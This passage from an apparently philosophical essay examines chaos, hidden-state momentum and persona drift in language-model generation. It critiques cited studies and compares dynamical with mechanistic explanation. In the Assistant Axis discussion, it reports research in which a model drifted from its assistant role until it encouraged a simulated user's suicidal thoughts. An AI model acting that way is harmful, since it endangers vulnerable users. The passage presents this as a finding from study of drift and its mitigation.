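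The results are good evidence of sensitivity, but ordinary generation can explain the jump without a separate set of laws. Under greedy decoding, a tiny change has no effect on the text unless the top two candidate tokens are nearly tied. If their logits are 10.000 and 9.999, a shift of 0.002 can reverse their order, and the new token then changes the input to every later step. How soon two runs separate would depend largely on how often such near-ties occur.

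The size of the initial change is another difficulty. The definition of chaos concerns arbitrarily small changes, but the model computed with 16-bit numbers, which cannot represent them. The researchers used changes of about 0.0004 and estimated that rounding hides changes in the network's activations below about 0.0005. Rounding may therefore have affected the early part of each run.

Jaca and colleagues connected the sensitivity to parts of the network. Attention and MLP layers tended to enlarge small differences, while the normalisation steps that rescale the residual stream limited them. They found the same pattern in Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they also limited how many recent tokens each position could attend to. With a window of one token, the change to the prompt could not spread and the runs never separated. With very small windows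 the runs separated almost at once, and with large windows they separated later. With medium windows, the model often produced enough identical tokens to push the altered prompt out of the window, after which the runs stayed together. This is fairly direct evidence that attention carries the difference forward.

### Chaos and random draws

Ordinary sampling makes such experiments much harder to interpret. Suppose the next token has a 52 per cent chance of being "so" and a 48 per cent chance of being "but". Two runs from the same text, with independent draws, will choose different tokens about half the time. This difference comes from sampling noise, so it doesn't show whether the model is sensitive to small changes.

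We can solve this by giving both runs the same random numbers, as Ravfogel and colleagues did for their counterfactuals. If a tiny change to the prompt raises the probability of "so" from 52 to 52.1 per cent, the two runs will then differ at this step only 0.1 per cent of the time. Over 500 such steps, the chance of at least one difference is about 39 per cent, and any difference is due to the change in the prompt. The regular structure that Jaca and colleagues found in the last layer's trajectories under greedy decoding broke down when they sampled at a temperature of 0.6. We may therefore learn little from greedy decoding about how models run in practice.

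### Does the state keep moving in one direction?

A trajectory might also have momentum, so that the direction of recent change predicts the direction of later change. Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs Beyond Surprisal*, tested this while studying how people read. He ran GPT-2 on ten human-written stories totalling about 10,000 words. At each word he fitted a straight line through the model's internal vectors for the previous three words, then compared the line's direction with that of the next few changes in the vectors. The score is the absolute cosine between the two directions, and random directions would score about 0.03.

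| Layer | Move to the current word | One word later | Three words later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 12 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 12 of 12 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Barenholtz concludes that persistence is near zero at "the predictive layer" and that the model recomputes its state from the full context at every word. The figures support this for layer 6, the layer he mainly used to predict people's reading times, but not for the final layer, which predicts the next token and where the score stays at 0.54.

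Even the 0.44 in layer 6 is weaker evidence of momentum than it looks. The fitted line ends at the previous word, where the move to the current word starts, so the two share a point. If the vectors for successive words were unrelated, this shared point alone would give an absolute cosine of about 0.5, because the move would tend to reverse the line's direction. Layer 6 may therefore have hardly any momentum. The high scores in the final layer need another explanation. The measure ignores the sign of the cosine, so a state that swings back and forth along one line scores as highly as one that keeps going in the same direction. A few dimensions with very large values could produce this back-and-forth movement.

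Even so, people read more slowly at words where the vector departed from the fitted line, and this held after Barenholtz accounted for how unexpected each word was. But GPT-2 was processing finished stories in this study, so the results do not show how its state changes when it generates text.

### The newest vector is not the whole state

Both studies followed the vector at the newest token, which is only part of what determines the next token. The full state of a generation is the whole text so far, plus any changes an intervention has made to the cache. A model can therefore stay in a mode even if the newest vector changes sharply from word to word. For example, a character in a story may remain angry for a page because the model keeps attending to the insult at the start, even though the vectors at "the" and "door" mostly encode grammar.

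Jaca and colleagues similarly found that distances between single vectors were noisy and matched changes in meaning poorly, so they also averaged over 16 tokens and compared vectors for whole sentences. They liken language models to delay systems, whose next state depends on a stretch of the past rather than on the latest moment. This weakens any argument from momentum. A model without momentum might still have persistent modes, but a smooth path through the newest vectors would not establish that it had one.

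### Drift in long conversations

Conversations give better evidence of slow change, because researchers can measure what a model does after many turns. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews studies in which models gradually stopped following their instructions or playing their assigned character. In one 2024 study, significant drift appeared within eight rounds. The researchers suggested that attention to the original instruction weakens as the conversation grows. If so, the drift would have a cause inside the network that circuits could describe.

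Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for an internal variable that tracks such drift. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer questions in 275 roles, such as a pirate or a reviewer, and as themselves. Then they averaged the residual stream over each set of answers and computed

Assistant Axis = mean vector for the default assistant − mean vector for the other roles

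The models stayed near the assistant end of this axis when users asked for practical help or code, but moved away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own processes. In one conversation, Llama drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the internal vectors within their normal range along the axis reduced such responses without making the models less capable. This intervention is the strongest evidence because it links position along the axis to what the models write.

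*ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in coding too. Its main example is a session of 1,242 turns with Claude Code, a coding agent. At 12 points in the session, the researchers put 25 test questions to each of 23 models, and another model rated, from 0 to 3, how much the answers still sounded like an assistant's. The average drift ranged from −0.15 to 0.83 points, depending on the model. This need not contradict Lu and colleagues, because they measured internal vectors, while *ContextEcho* measured the style of answers to test questions in very long sessions.

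Drift could continue indefinitely or settle down. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the replies started out similar to other models' but then moved towards a region typical of that model. The same happened when both copies had a neutral role, and selected debates ended in similar places when the researchers repeated them. When different models debated, some influenced their partners more than others did. Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

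Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like. One of their measures, however, cannot show that the regions are separate. For each model A and its nearest neighbour B, it divides the average squared distance between the two models' final replies by the spread of A's own replies. The average squared distance is always

spread of A + spread of B + squared distance between their centres

so the score exceeds 1 even if both models end in exactly the same region. With equal spreads, it would then be 2. The reported scores ran from 1.50 to 4.08. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are better evidence that each model has a typical destination. An attractor in the strict sense also has to pull a conversation back after something disturbs it. One could test this by replacing a model's partner for a few turns and then restoring the original one.

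Some kind of persistence is therefore well established, but its cause is not. A model's style could settle because its internal states have stable regions, or because each reply adds more text in that style for the model to continue. Kelly would call the second explanation inertia, and none of these studies rules it out.

### Impossible in principle or just impractical

The simplest reply to Kelly is that the loop has no missing ingredient. The weights and the text fix the probabilities at each step, and the sampling rule fixes how the program draws from them. The probability that a model ends up in a mode M is therefore

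P(M) = sum, over every text that ends in M, of p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token n)

where each probability is conditional on the text before that token. Persistence, thresholds and path dependence are all facts about this sum. Kelly accepts that the weights and the input determine the model's behaviour at every step, and he defends the new level partly on the ground that nobody can derive such patterns from the lower level in practice. That is a much weaker claim than his statement that existing frameworks cannot address them.

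With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible texts of just 20 tokens, far too many to add up their probabilities one by one. The total probability of a behaviour is often easy to estimate by sampling, since 1,000 rollouts give a rate near 50 per cent to within about three percentage points. But 1,000 rollouts will almost certainly miss a behaviour that occurs once in a million, and even a precise rate does not explain what produces the behaviour.

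There may often be no quicker way to find out what a model will write than to run it. This would limit prediction at every level, including Kelly's. But shortcuts sometimes exist, as in repetition loops, where a few escape probabilities can predict thousands of tokens. Researchers can learn whether a persona or an argument allows anything similar only by finding suitable variables and testing predictions based on them.

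### Dynamics and parts

Philosophers of neuroscience had a similar dispute before language models became important. Chemero and Silberstein argued that a dynamical model can explain behaviour without describing a mechanism. In a standard example, a person moves both index fingers from side to side in opposite phase and gradually speeds up. At a critical speed the fingers switch to moving together, and they do not switch back when the person slows down. One equation for the timing between the fingers predicts persistence, a threshold and path dependence, though it has no terms for neurons or muscles.

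Kaplan and Craver replied that such an equation describes the behaviour but does not yet explain it. On their view, as *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) summarises it, a model explains only if it maps onto the underlying mechanism. The mapping need not reach every detail. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes a looser version by Cao and Yamins that explicitly allows abstraction. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) uses the same idea to separate simulations that only reproduce a pattern from those that propose a cause. It also quotes Craver's warning that an explanation can fail because the phenomenon is fictitious. The asymmetry coefficient could fail in this way, because it would explain a difference between entering and leaving modes that nobody has yet measured.

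Bechtel and Abrahamsen combined the two approaches. In their main example, the daily rhythms of living cells, biologists first identified the parts, including a protein that slows its own production. But biologists cannot tell from the parts alone whether the protein's level will keep rising and falling or settle at a constant value. That depends on the rates and delays, so they also need equations whose variables stand for amounts of real molecules.

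A dynamical explanation seems the best model for explaining generation. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come close to one for repetition. They picked out MLP units associated with repeated text, reduced their activity to a few coordinates, and followed those coordinates token by token. In a representative example, the path moved from ordinary writing into the region for repetition and stayed there. Each coordinate corresponds to identifiable units, so researchers can change those units and test the effect. The path is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers chose the coordinates to separate repeated text from other text. It shows where the model is during a loop, but a dynamical explanation would also have to predict when the path enters the region and when it leaves.

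The Assistant Axis only partly meets the demand for an explanation in terms of parts. It is a direction inside the network, and intervening on it changes the conversation, but nobody has identified the components that move the model along it. If we had those components and a rule for how each reply changes the model's position on the axis before the next one, we could explain drift in terms of both parts and dynamics. That explanation would cover a longer stretch of behaviour than a circuit for one token does, but it would describe the same network and the same text.

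For now, the conversation studies mostly address the third question, how a model's rollouts are distributed, because they show where its conversations tend to go. The intervention on the Assistant Axis also shows one internal cause of that tendency. The chaos study is more relevant to the second question, why a particular rollout went as it did. For some pairs of texts, part of the explanation is that two tokens were nearly tied and a change of 0.0004 in the prompt reversed their order.
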